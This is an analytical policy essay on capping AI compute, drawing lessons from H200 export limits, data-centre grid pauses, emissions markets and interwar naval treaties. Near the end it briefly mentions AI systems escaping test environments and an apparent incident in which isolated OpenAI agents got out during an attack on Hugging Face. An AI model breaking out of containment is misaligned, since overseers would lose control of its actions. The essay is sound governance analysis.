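Nvidia may ship up to half as many H200s to China and Macau as it has shipped to American customers. This is an indexed cap, because the limit changes with a measured quantity. If Nvidia has shipped one million H200s to American customers, the limit is 500,000. If production problems kept the American total to 600,000, the limit would be 300,000. Under a fixed limit of 500,000, China and Macau could then receive almost as many chips as the United States.

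The formula suits the rule, which is meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and to protect American customers' supply. The rule isn't meant to keep Chinese compute below any particular level. At 40 percent of peak speed, 500,000 H200s could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for six training runs at Aguirre's limit. If Americans bought more H200s, the export limit would rise whether or not the chips had become more dangerous.

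The limit applies to each chip model separately, so Nvidia's sales of newer chips in the United States don't raise the limit for the H200. That limit would stop rising once American customers had moved on to newer chips. Nvidia could raise it by selling more H200s in the United States, but this would at least serve the aim of supplying American customers.

Eligible chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X comes just under the first limit. Officials set the limits with existing products in mind. Eligible chips must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so companies had less opportunity to design new chips to fit the limits, as Nvidia had done with the A800 and H20 under earlier rules.

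Exporters must also show that sales to China will not delay American orders or use manufacturing capacity needed to make chips for American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. Chips that enter the United States on their way to China face a 25 percent import duty. The government thus combined a limit on quantity with a charge on each sale.

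Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (May 2026) reported that ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200 chips but that Nvidia had delivered none. The Chinese government had discouraged the purchases, partly to support domestic chipmakers. Approved companies could buy up to 75,000 chips, or 750,000 in total if the limit applied to each of the ten.

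Some chips later reached China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter ending on 25 October 2026. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why.

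These numbers do not give a reliable total. The $2.4 billion includes other chips, and even if all of it had come from the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, each would have sold for only $4,000, far below the usual price. Nvidia must have sold most of them in other quarters or not yet counted them as sales. If all 600,000 were licensed exports, Nvidia would have needed to ship at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers to stay within the 50 percent limit.

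The H200 rule shows that a government can write an indexed cap on chips into law. But Beijing's import restrictions seem to have held back deliveries more than the American limit did, so the rule provides little evidence of how companies behave when such a cap binds.

### Data centres and the grid

Officials in Singapore, Ireland and Texas restricted new data centres mainly because of the electricity and other local resources the centres need. None of them capped the total electricity that existing data centres could use.

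| Place | What officials restricted | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | New data centres | 2019 to January 2022 | Small quotas, which companies compete for |
| Dublin area | Most new grid connections | November 2021 to December 2025 | Connections for data centres that supply enough generation or storage to match their demand |
| Texas | Grid approvals for large data centres | From 3 August 2026, with no public sign of an end by 28 November | Audit reports due on 10 December |

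**Singapore** has little land and few sources of renewable energy. Data centres used about 7 percent of its electricity in 2020. After its pause on new capacity, the government invited companies to compete for more, judging their projects on energy efficiency and benefits to the economy. It planned to allocate about 60 megawatts in the first round but in July 2023 awarded about 80 to four groups of companies, its first allocation in about four years. In 2024 it announced plans for at least 300 megawatts more, and in December 2025 it opened a second competition for at least 200.

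The quotas let the government choose which projects to approve and raise the total in stages, as some writers recommend for lifting an AI cap. But much of the demand moved across the border to Johor, Malaysia, so Singapore's limit affected the location of new data centres more than the total capacity built. A national limit on training could have a similar effect if developers were free to train abroad.

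The grid around Dublin could not easily supply the data centres that companies wanted to build. In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to consider whether each proposed data centre was in a congested area, could generate its own power, and could reduce its demand when supplies were short. The grid operator EirGrid then indicated that it did not expect to connect new data centres around Dublin until 2028.

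The restriction in Ireland did not stop data centres' electricity use from growing, because companies that already had contracts could keep expanding into the capacity they had reserved. Ireland's statistics office found that data centres' share of metered electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024. A cap on new chips or data centres might likewise take years to have much effect if companies had already ordered what they needed.

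The regulator replaced the four-year-old policy in December 2025. New data centres can now get a connection if they provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches their demand. They must also meet at least 80 percent of their annual demand with electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland, and have several years to do so. The amount of new capacity allowed depends on the electricity supply that companies can add. This makes sense when power is short, but it would let companies with enough money expand their computing as far as they liked.

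Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that large electricity users had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centres. The record peak demand on the state's main grid was about 91 gigawatts. Abbott said the audit was necessary because some of the data centres had not answered a required survey about their water and power use.

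ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, postponed its first group study of large connections and stopped approving the start-up of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. The pause had no fixed end date and would last until the governor's audit of data centres was complete. Regulators would refuse connections to companies that did not cooperate. In August, ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

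National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* shows how misleading the original requests were. In September ERCOT conditionally put 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top category for the study and excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts. Even a cap at half the original 474 gigawatts would have allowed more than three times the top category's total. A regulator limiting AI compute could likewise set the cap too high by relying on companies' announced plans.

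A second pause began on 21 September, when Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners found some permits were still going through. The regulator suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system, and made companies apply on paper. It resumed normal reviews in mid-November because ERCOT had finished collecting information about effects on local communities.

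By 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid approvals, though some reports treated the whole freeze as over. Commissioners planned to discuss the audit reports on 17 December. The pause began with an audit, but politics may matter more than the audit reports in deciding how long it lasts. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and has promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes stricter laws.

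Companies can avoid the grid pause by generating all their own power or building in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's network. According to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*, some will probably install private gas generators. A limit meant to slow AI would have to cover this electricity too, which would be harder to track because a utility might not meter it.

Such limits are also far too loose to enforce the lower training caps. A site just under 75 megawatts could power up to 60,000 H100s, ignoring cooling and networking. At 40 percent of peak speed, these chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI limit, in about half a day. They would need about 16 months to reach Aguirre's limit of 10^27. A power restriction at this level could therefore slow runs of that size only if developers had no larger site already operating and could not combine several smaller ones.

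## Fixed limits in emissions trading and naval treaties

Most limits on chips and data centres are only a few years old, and officials dropped or rewrote several before anyone could see their full effect. Emissions markets and naval treaties have longer records. In an emissions market, a government caps the total pollution from a group of companies, issues permits that add up to the cap, and lets the companies trade them. The permit price rises as the cap becomes more binding and falls to near zero when it is slack. The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 capped the size, guns and total tonnage of warships, but did not let countries trade their allowances.

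### The Los Angeles permit market

In October 1993 the air regulator for the Los Angeles area, the South Coast Air Quality Management District (AQMD), adopted the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, or RECLAIM. It covered almost 400 power plants, refineries and factories. Each received yearly credits for its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and the regulator reduced the total number of credits every year until 2003. A facility could cut its emissions to match its credits or buy credits from others. Credits expired at the end of their year, so companies could not save them.

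At first, the cap was too high to constrain emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002) found that early allocations were 40 to 60 percent above actual emissions. The regulator had based them on pre-recession output, partly to win industry's support. Credits for 1994 sold for $26 a ton, and companies got used to buying credits instead of installing pollution controls. By May 1998, investment in controls was about a fifth of the projected rate.

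Wyman (2007), in *RECLAIM*, compares emissions with the supply of credits in each year. The prices below come from EPA and the regulator.

| Year | Emissions (tons) | Credits (tons) | Average price of that year's credits, per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25,314 | 40,127 | $26 |
| 1998 | 20,982 | 24,678 | $451 |
| 1999 | 20,775 | 21,013 | $1,827 |
| 2000 | 20,491 | 17,197 | $45,609 |
| 2001 | 15,721 | 15,693 | $3,866 (bought in 2002) |
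| 2002 | 10,943 | 14,044 | Under $2,000 (bought in early 2003) |

By the summer of 2000, California's demand for electricity had grown 14 percent in four years while its generating capacity had grown 2 percent, and a drought in the Northwest had cut the supply of hydropower. Power companies in the RECLAIM market restarted old boilers and generated 74 percent more electricity than in the previous summer. They had received about 14 percent of the credits for 2000 but bought 67 percent of the credits sold that were due to expire in December, according to South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001). In February 2001 the price of credits reached $62 a pound, or $124,000 a ton.

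Total emissions in 2000 were slightly lower than in 1999. But the supply of credits fell by 18 percent, as scheduled, just when power plants needed more of them. The 1999 supply would have covered all emissions in 2000.

Companies could not increase the supply of credits quickly. EPA thinks they would have had to order pollution controls in about 1998 to have them working in time. Wyman also blames EPA for not approving rules that would have let facilities earn credits by cleaning up vehicles and other smaller sources. EPA worried that some of those cuts might have happened anyway or might be hard to measure. High prices did little to reduce demand, because power companies could pass the cost on to their customers.

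Credits saved from earlier years would have covered the shortfall in 2000. By Wyman's figures, companies left about 42,000 tons of credits unused from 1994 to 1999, and the shortfall was about 3,300 tons. But EPA argues that saving credits would have delayed pollution controls even further. Wyman's figures support this, since the unused credits would have let companies keep emitting at the 2000 level through 2005, while the cap fell by more than a quarter.

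Traders seem to have expected the shortage to pass. South Coast AQMD's *Annual RECLAIM Audit Report for 2000 Compliance Year* (2002) puts the average price in 2000 of credits valid in 2010 at $4,915 a ton, about a ninth of the price of credits valid in 2000.

### Removing the power plants

South Coast AQMD's *Rule 2015. Backstop Provisions* (1993) required officials to review the market if prices or emissions rose too high, but it did not automatically change the number of credits. If the average price exceeded $15,000 a ton, officials had six months to report on how well the market's enforcement was working. If emissions exceeded the supply of credits by 5 percent, they had to propose changes.

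Prices jumped in June 2000. The regulator's board asked for options in October, received them in January, and changed the rules on 11 May 2001, 11 months after the jump. The board removed power plants from the market, required them to install controls, and charged them $7.50 for each pound they emitted above their allocations. This equals $15,000 a ton, the same price that triggered a review.

The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that the power plants would be out of the credit market for three years, and that power producers had pressed for changes because the credits were raising the price of electricity. California's electricity auction paid every generator the price of the most expensive one, which was often a generator buying credits. Wyman cites an official estimate that this added between $500 million and $2 billion to power costs that summer.

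Prices fell soon after the change. Credits for 2001 averaged $3,866 a ton during 2002 (South Coast AQMD, 2003). By mid-2003, 39 facilities had applied to install controls that would cut emissions by more than 2,800 tons a year (South Coast AQMD, *Progress Report on Installation of NOx Control Equipment at RECLAIM Facilities*, 2003).

Some companies thought the regulator should have left the market alone because facilities were already ordering equipment in response to high prices. The regulator agreed that these orders would eventually bring prices down, but expected prices to stay high until the equipment was running. It is hard to say how much of the later fall in emissions came from the new rules. EPA's main recommendation was to publish contingency plans in advance, such as a set fee during price spikes, so that companies could take them into account.

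The cap was slack again by 2003, when emissions were about 20 percent below the supply of credits (Luong, Chau and colleagues, 2005). In January 2005 the board adopted further cuts of more than 20 percent, to take full effect by 2011. South Coast AQMD is now replacing the market for nitrogen oxides with direct rules on equipment.

### The European surplus

The European Union started its Emissions Trading System in 2005. Each allowance permits a company to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases. When the 2008 recession reduced industrial output, emissions fell but the cap did not. Unlike in Los Angeles, companies could save unused allowances. By the end of 2012 they held about 1.75 billion spare allowances, enough to cover more than an average year's emissions over the next 13 years.

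Besides the recession, international credits also added to the surplus. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) notes that companies could use about 1.1 billion of these credits, which came from emission cuts outside the EU. The credits made the cap looser than its official number, and by subtraction, the surplus would have been about 650 million without them.

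The EU agreed on a remedy, the Market Stability Reserve, in 2015, when allowances cost well below €10 a tonne (Budín 2026, *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*). The reserve began operating in 2019, more than ten years after the recession began.

Each year the European Commission, the EU's executive, works out the surplus:

surplus = allowances issued and credits used since 2008 − emissions since 2008 − allowances cancelled or held in the reserve

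It publishes the result by early June. From September, governments auction fewer or more allowances over the next 12 months, following a fixed rule.

| Surplus at the end of the year | Adjustment over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | 24 percent of the surplus goes into the reserve |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The amount above 833 million goes into the reserve |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
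| Below 400 million | 100 million allowances leave the reserve |

The surplus was about 1,148 million allowances at the end of 2024, so 24 percent of it, or 276 million, went into the reserve. At the end of 2025 it was 1,023 million, so the withdrawal was 190 million. The two formulas give almost the same answer at 1,096 million, about 263 million allowances, so a small error in measuring the surplus near that level changes the withdrawal only slightly. But at 400 million, a difference of one allowance determines whether companies get another 100 million.

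If this rule had applied to the surplus of 1.75 billion, and new supply had otherwise matched emissions, three annual withdrawals would have reduced it to 833 million. That is much faster than the political process, although the withdrawal based on the surplus at the end of 2025 still runs 8 to 20 months later, from September 2026 to August 2027. The rule is also much weaker against a shortage than against a surplus. The first withdrawal from a surplus of 1.75 billion would be 420 million allowances, but the reserve can release at most 100 million a year.

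Gas and electricity prices soared in the energy crisis of 2022, which exposed another limit of the rule: it responds to the number of spare allowances but not to energy prices. Carbon Pulse's *EU's Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reports that the surplus announced in 2026 was the first to fall below a key threshold. That threshold must be 1,096 million allowances, so the surplus was higher in every earlier year, and the reserve kept withdrawing allowances throughout the crisis.

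Politicians have also kept changing the rule. A 2018 law required the EU, from 2023, to permanently cancel any allowances in the reserve beyond the number auctioned the previous year, according to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* (2026). A 2023 law replaced that moving threshold with a fixed 400 million. By the end of 2024 the EU had cancelled 3.2 billion allowances, The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits* reports. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances above the threshold and keep them as a buffer. In its wider review in July, it proposed raising the cap itself and changing the reserve's rules again, according to Sandbag's *EU ETS review* (2026).

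### Limits on warships

The Washington treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It also limited each navy's total battleship tonnage, allowing Japan three-fifths as much as Britain or the United States. The limit on each ship resembles a cap on a single training run, while the limit on the whole fleet is closer to a cap on a company's yearly R&D compute.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended a ban on new battleships to 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy, and set limits on cruisers. It allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. It limited light cruisers, which could have guns of up to 6.1 inches, by each country's total tonnage: 143,500 for the United States, 192,200 for Britain and 100,450 for Japan. But a single light cruiser could displace 10,000 tons, as much as a heavy one. According to the history blog Naval Gazing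 (2019), the USS *Brooklyn* was one of the ships that resulted.

Designers thus built up to the limit on size while keeping within the limit on guns, much as Nvidia kept the A800's arithmetic speed while slowing its data exchange. The limit on total tonnage also meant choosing between larger ships and more ships. The American total was enough for 14 light cruisers of the maximum size or about 20 of 7,000 tons.

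Japan wanted naval equality with Britain and the United States. According to *London Naval Treaties*, it announced in 1934 that it would not extend the treaties beyond 1936, and it began planning the huge *Yamato* battleships. Its delegates walked out of new talks in London on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they believed they would win an arms race.

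On 25 March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a treaty without Japan. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and reduced the gun limit to 14 inches, but it could not limit the number of ships while Japan's large navy stayed outside the treaty. The Americans insisted on an "escalator clause" that would restore the old 16-inch gun limit if any country that had signed the Washington treaty refused the new one. Japan refused, and the limit returned to 16 inches in 1937.

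The change came too late for Britain's new *King George V* battleships, which kept the 14-inch guns the navy had designed them around. Ships, like pollution controls, take years to plan and build, so a corrected limit may not help anyone who has already committed to a design.

Raising the tonnage limit took longer because the treaty did not set a new number in advance. The Office of the Historian's *Protocol signed June 30, 1938* lists American diplomatic messages on the subject from February 1938. In Hansard (1938), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the navy minister Duff Cooper says talks had lasted three months. The three governments agreed on 30 June to raise the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

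The democracies had little reliable information about what Japan was building. According to the blog Navy General Board, they lacked the solid evidence needed to accuse another country of cheating, so they used the clause to hedge. The *Yamato* turned out to displace more than 60,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns, so even the higher limits were far below the ship they were meant to counter.

### How quickly each limit changed

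| Limit | How it failed | Correction | Time taken | Rule set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECLAIM, 1994–1999 | Slack | Scheduled yearly reductions | About 6 years | Yes, but it took no account of demand |
| RECLAIM, 2000–2001 | Too tight | Power plants removed and charged a fee | 11 months | Review only |
| EU allowances after 2008 | Too loose | Market Stability Reserve | About 7 years to agree, 4 more to start | No |
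| Gun limit of 1936 | Too tight for the countries that accepted it | Rose from 14 to 16 inches | About a year | Yes, including the new number |
| Battleship tonnage, 1938 | Too tight for the countries that accepted it | Rose from 35,000 to 45,000 tons | 3 months of talks | A procedure, but no new number |

The limits that were too tight changed within about a year, while the ones that were too loose lasted for six years or more. This is likely because a tight limit immediately hurts companies or navies with the power to complain, while a loose one harms people who may not notice. In Los Angeles, environmental groups objected to the generous allocations, but the regulator left them in place until the scheduled cuts took effect. Better training methods would make a compute cap too loose, and developers would probably complain to the regulator far less than if the cap had become too tight. Export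 officials took 11 to 37 months to close gaps in the limits on chips, which is slow but faster than the EU.

It is less clear how much a rule written in advance speeds up a correction. The EU had no such rule and took longest, but it also needed the agreement of its parliament and many national governments, whereas one regional board could change RECLAIM and three governments could change the naval limit. The naval case suggests that a good trigger is one that everyone can observe. Everyone could see that Japan had refused to sign, so the gun limit could rise without an investigation, but raising the tonnage limit depended on ships that Japan was hiding. An AI treaty could similarly allow a higher cap if a named country had not joined by a certain date, but a clause about secret training runs would need much better intelligence.

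### Differences from a compute cap

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a company emits it, so regulators can let companies trade allowances freely. The harm from nitrogen oxides depends more on location. Fowlie, Holland and Mansur describe heated opposition to emissions trading over its effects on places where minority populations live.

The difference is even larger for compute, because the danger depends on what a developer does with it. Suppose ten developers each had permits for 10^26 FLOP and nine sold theirs to the tenth. Total compute would not change, but the buyer could do a single run of 10^27 FLOP, the level at which Aguirre would forbid training. Joel Christoph proposes tradable permits for compute, which the next section discusses, but concedes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that "compute is not harm".

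As companies improve their methods, a FLOP produces more capability each year, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide doesn't become more harmful. The supply of RECLAIM credits fell by a factor of 3.2 over nine years, and many companies were still unprepared. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a cap meant to hold capability constant would have to fall by the same factor in about 13 months.

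Compute is easier to measure in some ways. Christoph points out that cloud companies already record and bill for its use, although developers could split up their runs to stay below a threshold. When a facility's emissions data were missing, RECLAIM required it to hold credits for its potential emissions. A compute regulator could likewise assume that chips ran at peak speed whenever their logs were missing. If they normally ran at 40 percent of peak, this would multiply the recorded compute for those hours by 2.5, which would give developers a strong reason to keep complete logs.

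Warships are much easier to count than AI training runs. A battleship takes years to build and its construction is hard to hide, yet Japan still concealed the size of the *Yamato*. A training run above MIRI's limit can take less than a day and leaves nothing comparable for outsiders to see.

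## Fixed amounts, prices and mixtures of the two

A cap leaves the cost of compliance uncertain, as companies in Los Angeles found in 2000, while a tax leaves the quantity uncertain. If a regulator knew everyone's costs in advance, the choice would not matter, because for any cap there is a tax that leads companies to use the same amount. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the American economist Martin Weitzman worked out which does better when the regulator has to act before knowing the costs.

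### Weitzman's rule

Weitzman's regulator wants more of something good, such as clean air. For AI, the good thing is restraint, meaning compute that developers would have used but don't. Restraint has a benefit, because it reduces danger, and a cost, because some work doesn't get done. Each further unit brings less benefit than the one before and costs more. The regulator sets either an amount or a price and has to keep it for a while. Developers then find out their true costs and respond. The result is

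advantage of a price over a fixed amount = σ² × (C″ + B″) / (2 × C″²)

C″ is the slope of marginal cost, or how much more each unit of restraint costs than the one before. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit. It is negative, and a large negative value means harm rises steeply if there is too little restraint. σ² is the variance of the cost shock, which is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of marginal cost. A positive result favours a price, and a negative one favours a cap.

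Suppose C″ = 1. If B″ = −4, the result is σ² × (1 − 4) / 2, or −1.5σ², so the cap is better. If B″ = −0.25, the result is σ² × (1 − 0.25) / 2, or +0.375σ², so the price is better.

Suppose each unit of restraint costs developers $1 more than the regulator expected. Under a cap, they hold back as much as before, while under a price they hold back one unit less, which brings their marginal cost back down to the price. The best amount of restraint is between these two and depends on the slope of the benefits.

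| After a $1 rise in marginal cost | Steep harm (B″ = −4) | Gentle harm (B″ = −0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Best reduction in restraint | 0.2 units | 0.8 units |
| Reduction under a cap | 0 | 0 |
| Reduction under a price | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Loss under a cap | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| Loss under a price | $1.60 | $0.025 |

The losses differ by $1.50 and $0.375, as in the formula. The formula omits uncertainty about the benefits because a regulator who misjudges the danger will set the cap and the price equally badly. The choice between a cap and a price would also not matter if the regulator could revise either one instantly, but real corrections are slow, as the limits on chip exports showed.

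The formula treats all developers as one. With several developers, a price has a further advantage over separate fixed quotas, because those who can cut back cheaply do most of the cutting. If five developers had independent costs, the result for steep harm would change from −1.5σ² to +0.1σ². But AI developers buy similar chips and learn similar methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.8, the result is −1.18σ², and the cap is still clearly better.

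### Sudden harm and gradual harm

Calero applies the same reasoning to AI. He thinks caps suit catastrophic misuse and loss of control, where harm might jump once models pass some level of ability, and that taxes suit unemployment and other social harms, which should grow more smoothly. A tax also lets the most valuable work continue while pricing out the rest.

The argument for a cap is weaker if nobody knows at what level of compute the harm jumps. Suppose a catastrophe costing $30 trillion will happen once a training run passes some level, which is equally likely to be in any of the three tenfold steps between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP. Each tenfold step then adds a one-in-three chance of catastrophe, or $10 trillion of expected harm. Expected harm rises in a straight line across these steps even though the actual harm would come all at once, and under Weitzman's rule that favours a price.

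In this example the right price would be $10 trillion for each tenfold increase. No company could pay that, so the tax would work as a ban. If the total chance of catastrophe were one in a thousand, the price would be $10 billion, which a large developer might pay. So when nobody knows where the jump is, the argument for a strict limit depends mostly on how likely and how large the catastrophe is.

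The dangerous level of compute also falls as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a cap set at half the dangerous level is too loose after about eight months. A fixed tax becomes too low for the same reason. Better methods also make each FLOP more valuable, so developers will pay the tax on more FLOPs just as each one becomes more dangerous.

In a footnote, Weitzman covers the case where the marginal cost and marginal benefit of restraint tend to rise together. The advantage of a price then falls by their covariance divided by C″. Suppose that in the gentle case above, marginal benefit rises by 50 cents for every dollar that marginal cost rises. The covariance is then 0.5σ², and the advantage of a price changes from +0.375σ² to −0.125σ². Something that raises both, such as better training methods, can therefore make a cap the better choice even where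 harm rises smoothly.

Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The regulator in his model knows the average harm per unit but not which buyers cause most of it, and wants the policy that does best in the worst case. For a harmful good, that policy is a ceiling on how much each buyer may have, even though the regulator could choose any schedule of prices. A tax does badly if the buyers willing to pay most also do the most harm, because they keep buying. If the regulator knows that the buyers willing to pay most do less harm, a uniform tax can be best.

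Calero suspects that a tax may work badly for AI. If the main danger is AI systems speeding up AI research, the companies willing to pay most for compute may be the ones closest to building such systems.

Charging developers for the harm itself doesn't solve the problem either. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer who is more optimistic about the risks than the public is. A developer who expects to do little damage also expects to pay little for it, and the regulator can't correct for that expectation because it can't observe it. In the paper's solution, the regulator either approves a system or orders a test on a limited number of users, and after a test decides whether to allow a full release. This works in the model because a limited test can do only limited harm, which may not be true of a system that could escape from the test.

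### Combining a cap with a price

A regulator can also combine a fixed amount with a price, as Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed for pollution in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*. Christiansen and Smith (2013) explain in *Emissions Taxes and Abatement Regulation under Uncertainty* that this scheme combines tradable permits with an upper and a lower limit on their price, and that it does better than permits or a tax alone if the government chooses the levels well. Kang lists Pizer (2002) among later studies that developed the comparison and applied it to particular policies.

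Suppose a government issues permits for 100 units of compute a year. It sells extra permits to anyone at $50 (the safety valve) and buys permits back whenever the price would otherwise fall below $10 (the price floor). Each additional unit on the market lowers the price by $1.

| Demand for compute | Cap alone | Tax of $30 | Cap with valve and floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 units at $4 | 74 units at $30 | 94 units at $10 |
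| As expected | 100 units at $30 | 100 units at $30 | 100 units at $30 |
| High | 100 units at $80 | 150 units at $30 | 130 units at $50 |

The mixture works as a cap when demand is close to what the government expected, and as a tax when demand is very high or very low. A safety valve in Los Angeles would have kept power companies running in 2000 without permit prices reaching $45,000, and a price floor would have tightened the European carbon market as soon as the recession left companies with spare allowances.

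The obvious objection to a safety valve for AI is that it lets developers buy the right to cause a catastrophe. If the cap marks the most compute that developers can use safely, the 30 extra units in the last row are the ones the law was supposed to prevent. Roberts and Spence's mixture makes sense only if the harm from going somewhat over the cap is about equal to the price of the extra permits.

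The government can partly answer this objection by selling only a limited reserve. If it had 20 extra permits to sell, companies would buy all of them when demand was high, and the price would rise to $60. The true cap would be 120 units, and the government would have to set that total below the dangerous level. The reserve would give some relief from a moderate surprise but none from a large one. A price floor doesn't have this problem, because it can only reduce the amount of compute.

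**Saving permits** for later years is another common way to soften a cap. It spreads a shortage or surplus over time, but it is much riskier for compute than for carbon. The abstract of *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* recommends it for stock pollutants. These build up over time, so the total released matters more than the year of release.

A developer with a yearly permit for 2 × 10^26 FLOP could save its permits for five years and then do a single run of 10^27 FLOP. If methods improved threefold a year, each FLOP would by then achieve 81 times as much as in the first year, so the run would use about 400 times the effective compute that the first year's permit allowed. To prevent this, a regulator could cut saved permits to a third of their value each year, or make them expire, as permits did in Los Angeles.

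### A tax below a hard cap

Calero's own proposal taxes compute use below a hard cap, which no company can pay to exceed. The cap limits the total R&D compute that each company may use in a year. The tax is progressive and starts at a level of use high enough to spare small developers. A separate cap on each training run serves as a backstop.

A mixed system might work like this, with invented tax rates. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars, so suppose that 10^27 FLOP costs $1 billion. Each year, a company pays no tax on its first 2 × 10^27 FLOP, 50 percent on the next 3 × 10^27, and 200 percent on the next 5 × 10^27, which takes it to the hard cap of 10^28. If it uses 8 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, it pays $8 billion for compute and $7.5 billion in tax.

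Calero wants the tax to slow growth before companies reach the cap, which would give society more time to adapt to gradual changes. The tax would restrain companies less over time, because they would be willing to pay more as their methods improved. He sees this partly as an advantage, since a tax that allows some growth lets less overhang build up than a fixed cap does. He would keep the hard cap for risks that could arrive suddenly.

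In *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010) find that the best price schedule rises more steeply when the regulator is more uncertain about costs across the whole industry, and less steeply when it can see that companies differ. Nobody knows what it would cost AI developers to give up a large share of their research, which suggests a steep schedule, and a steep enough schedule is nearly a cap.

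A tax alone would be a poor way to stop runs of a particular size, because the regulator would have to guess the rate that deters them. Taxes set for other purposes may be far too low. One proposal to cut emissions would charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the power use given in the first section, a run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would consume about 870 million kilowatt-hours, ignoring cooling and networking. The tax would be about $45 million, while the chips would cost around $3 billion and could be reused.

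Calero estimates that final training runs take only about a tenth of R&D compute, though he concedes this figure comes mainly from one company in one year. His design is mainly meant to cover experiments, because most new methods come from them. He would measure the total by counting the FLOP in all activities, including failed runs.

The larger total is also easier to hide. A company could record research as customer service, or split itself into several companies that each had an allowance. An auditor could subtract inference from the total capacity a company owns and compare the remainder with its reported R&D, but this only works if the company reports its inference honestly. The cap on single runs helps because a very large training run is hard to pass off as something else. It also stops a company from putting its whole yearly allowance into one model. In the example above, such a model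 could be ten times larger than Aguirre's limit.

Calero raises two further problems that the backstop doesn't solve. Company caps hold back only the leaders, so followers can catch up and more companies would have dangerous models. Companies also learn from one another and from published research. He suggests that governments might also need to cap the whole field. Somebody would then have to divide that total among the companies, which tradable permits are designed to do.

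### Tradable permits for AI

Christoph proposes a total cap on compute for "high-stakes" training runs, with permits that developers would buy at auction and could trade. The number of permits a run needs would depend on a risk multiplier based on independent evaluations:

permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

A run of 10^26 FLOP would need permits for 2 × 10^26 FLOP with a multiplier of 2, but for 5 × 10^25 with a multiplier of 0.5, so a developer could save money by improving its safeguards. Random audits and rising penalties, meant to make complying cheaper than cheating, would replace constant inspection.

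Christoph uses the multiplier to answer the objection that compute is more harmful in some uses than in others. Calero thinks this difference makes trading a poor fit for AI, because a FLOP spent on research at a leading company is not interchangeable with one used at a startup. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* supports his view, finding that fixed limits can do better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, even if the permits trade at rates that reflect their expected benefits.

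With the multiplier, the government also no longer controls total compute. If every developer's multiplier fell from 1 to 0.5, they could do twice as much training with the same permits. That is fine if their safeguards halved the risk, but any error in the evaluations would loosen the whole cap. To stop one developer from buying enough permits for a very large run, the regulator could add Calero's cap on single runs or raise the multiplier with the size of the run.

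*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests how to calculate such weights, borrowing from the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans. It scales a model's effective training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach into other systems. If the scores are multiplied, a model that scores 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach counts for a tenth of its compute. Highly capable models have a minimum score for reach, so that the formula does not treat a model in an isolated test environment as harmless. The attack on Hugging Face shows that isolation can fail, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated.

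These weights have a weakness when used for a cap. The autonomy score compares each model with the most autonomous one so far, so as the best systems become more autonomous, an unchanged model scores lower and needs fewer permits, although it is no less dangerous.

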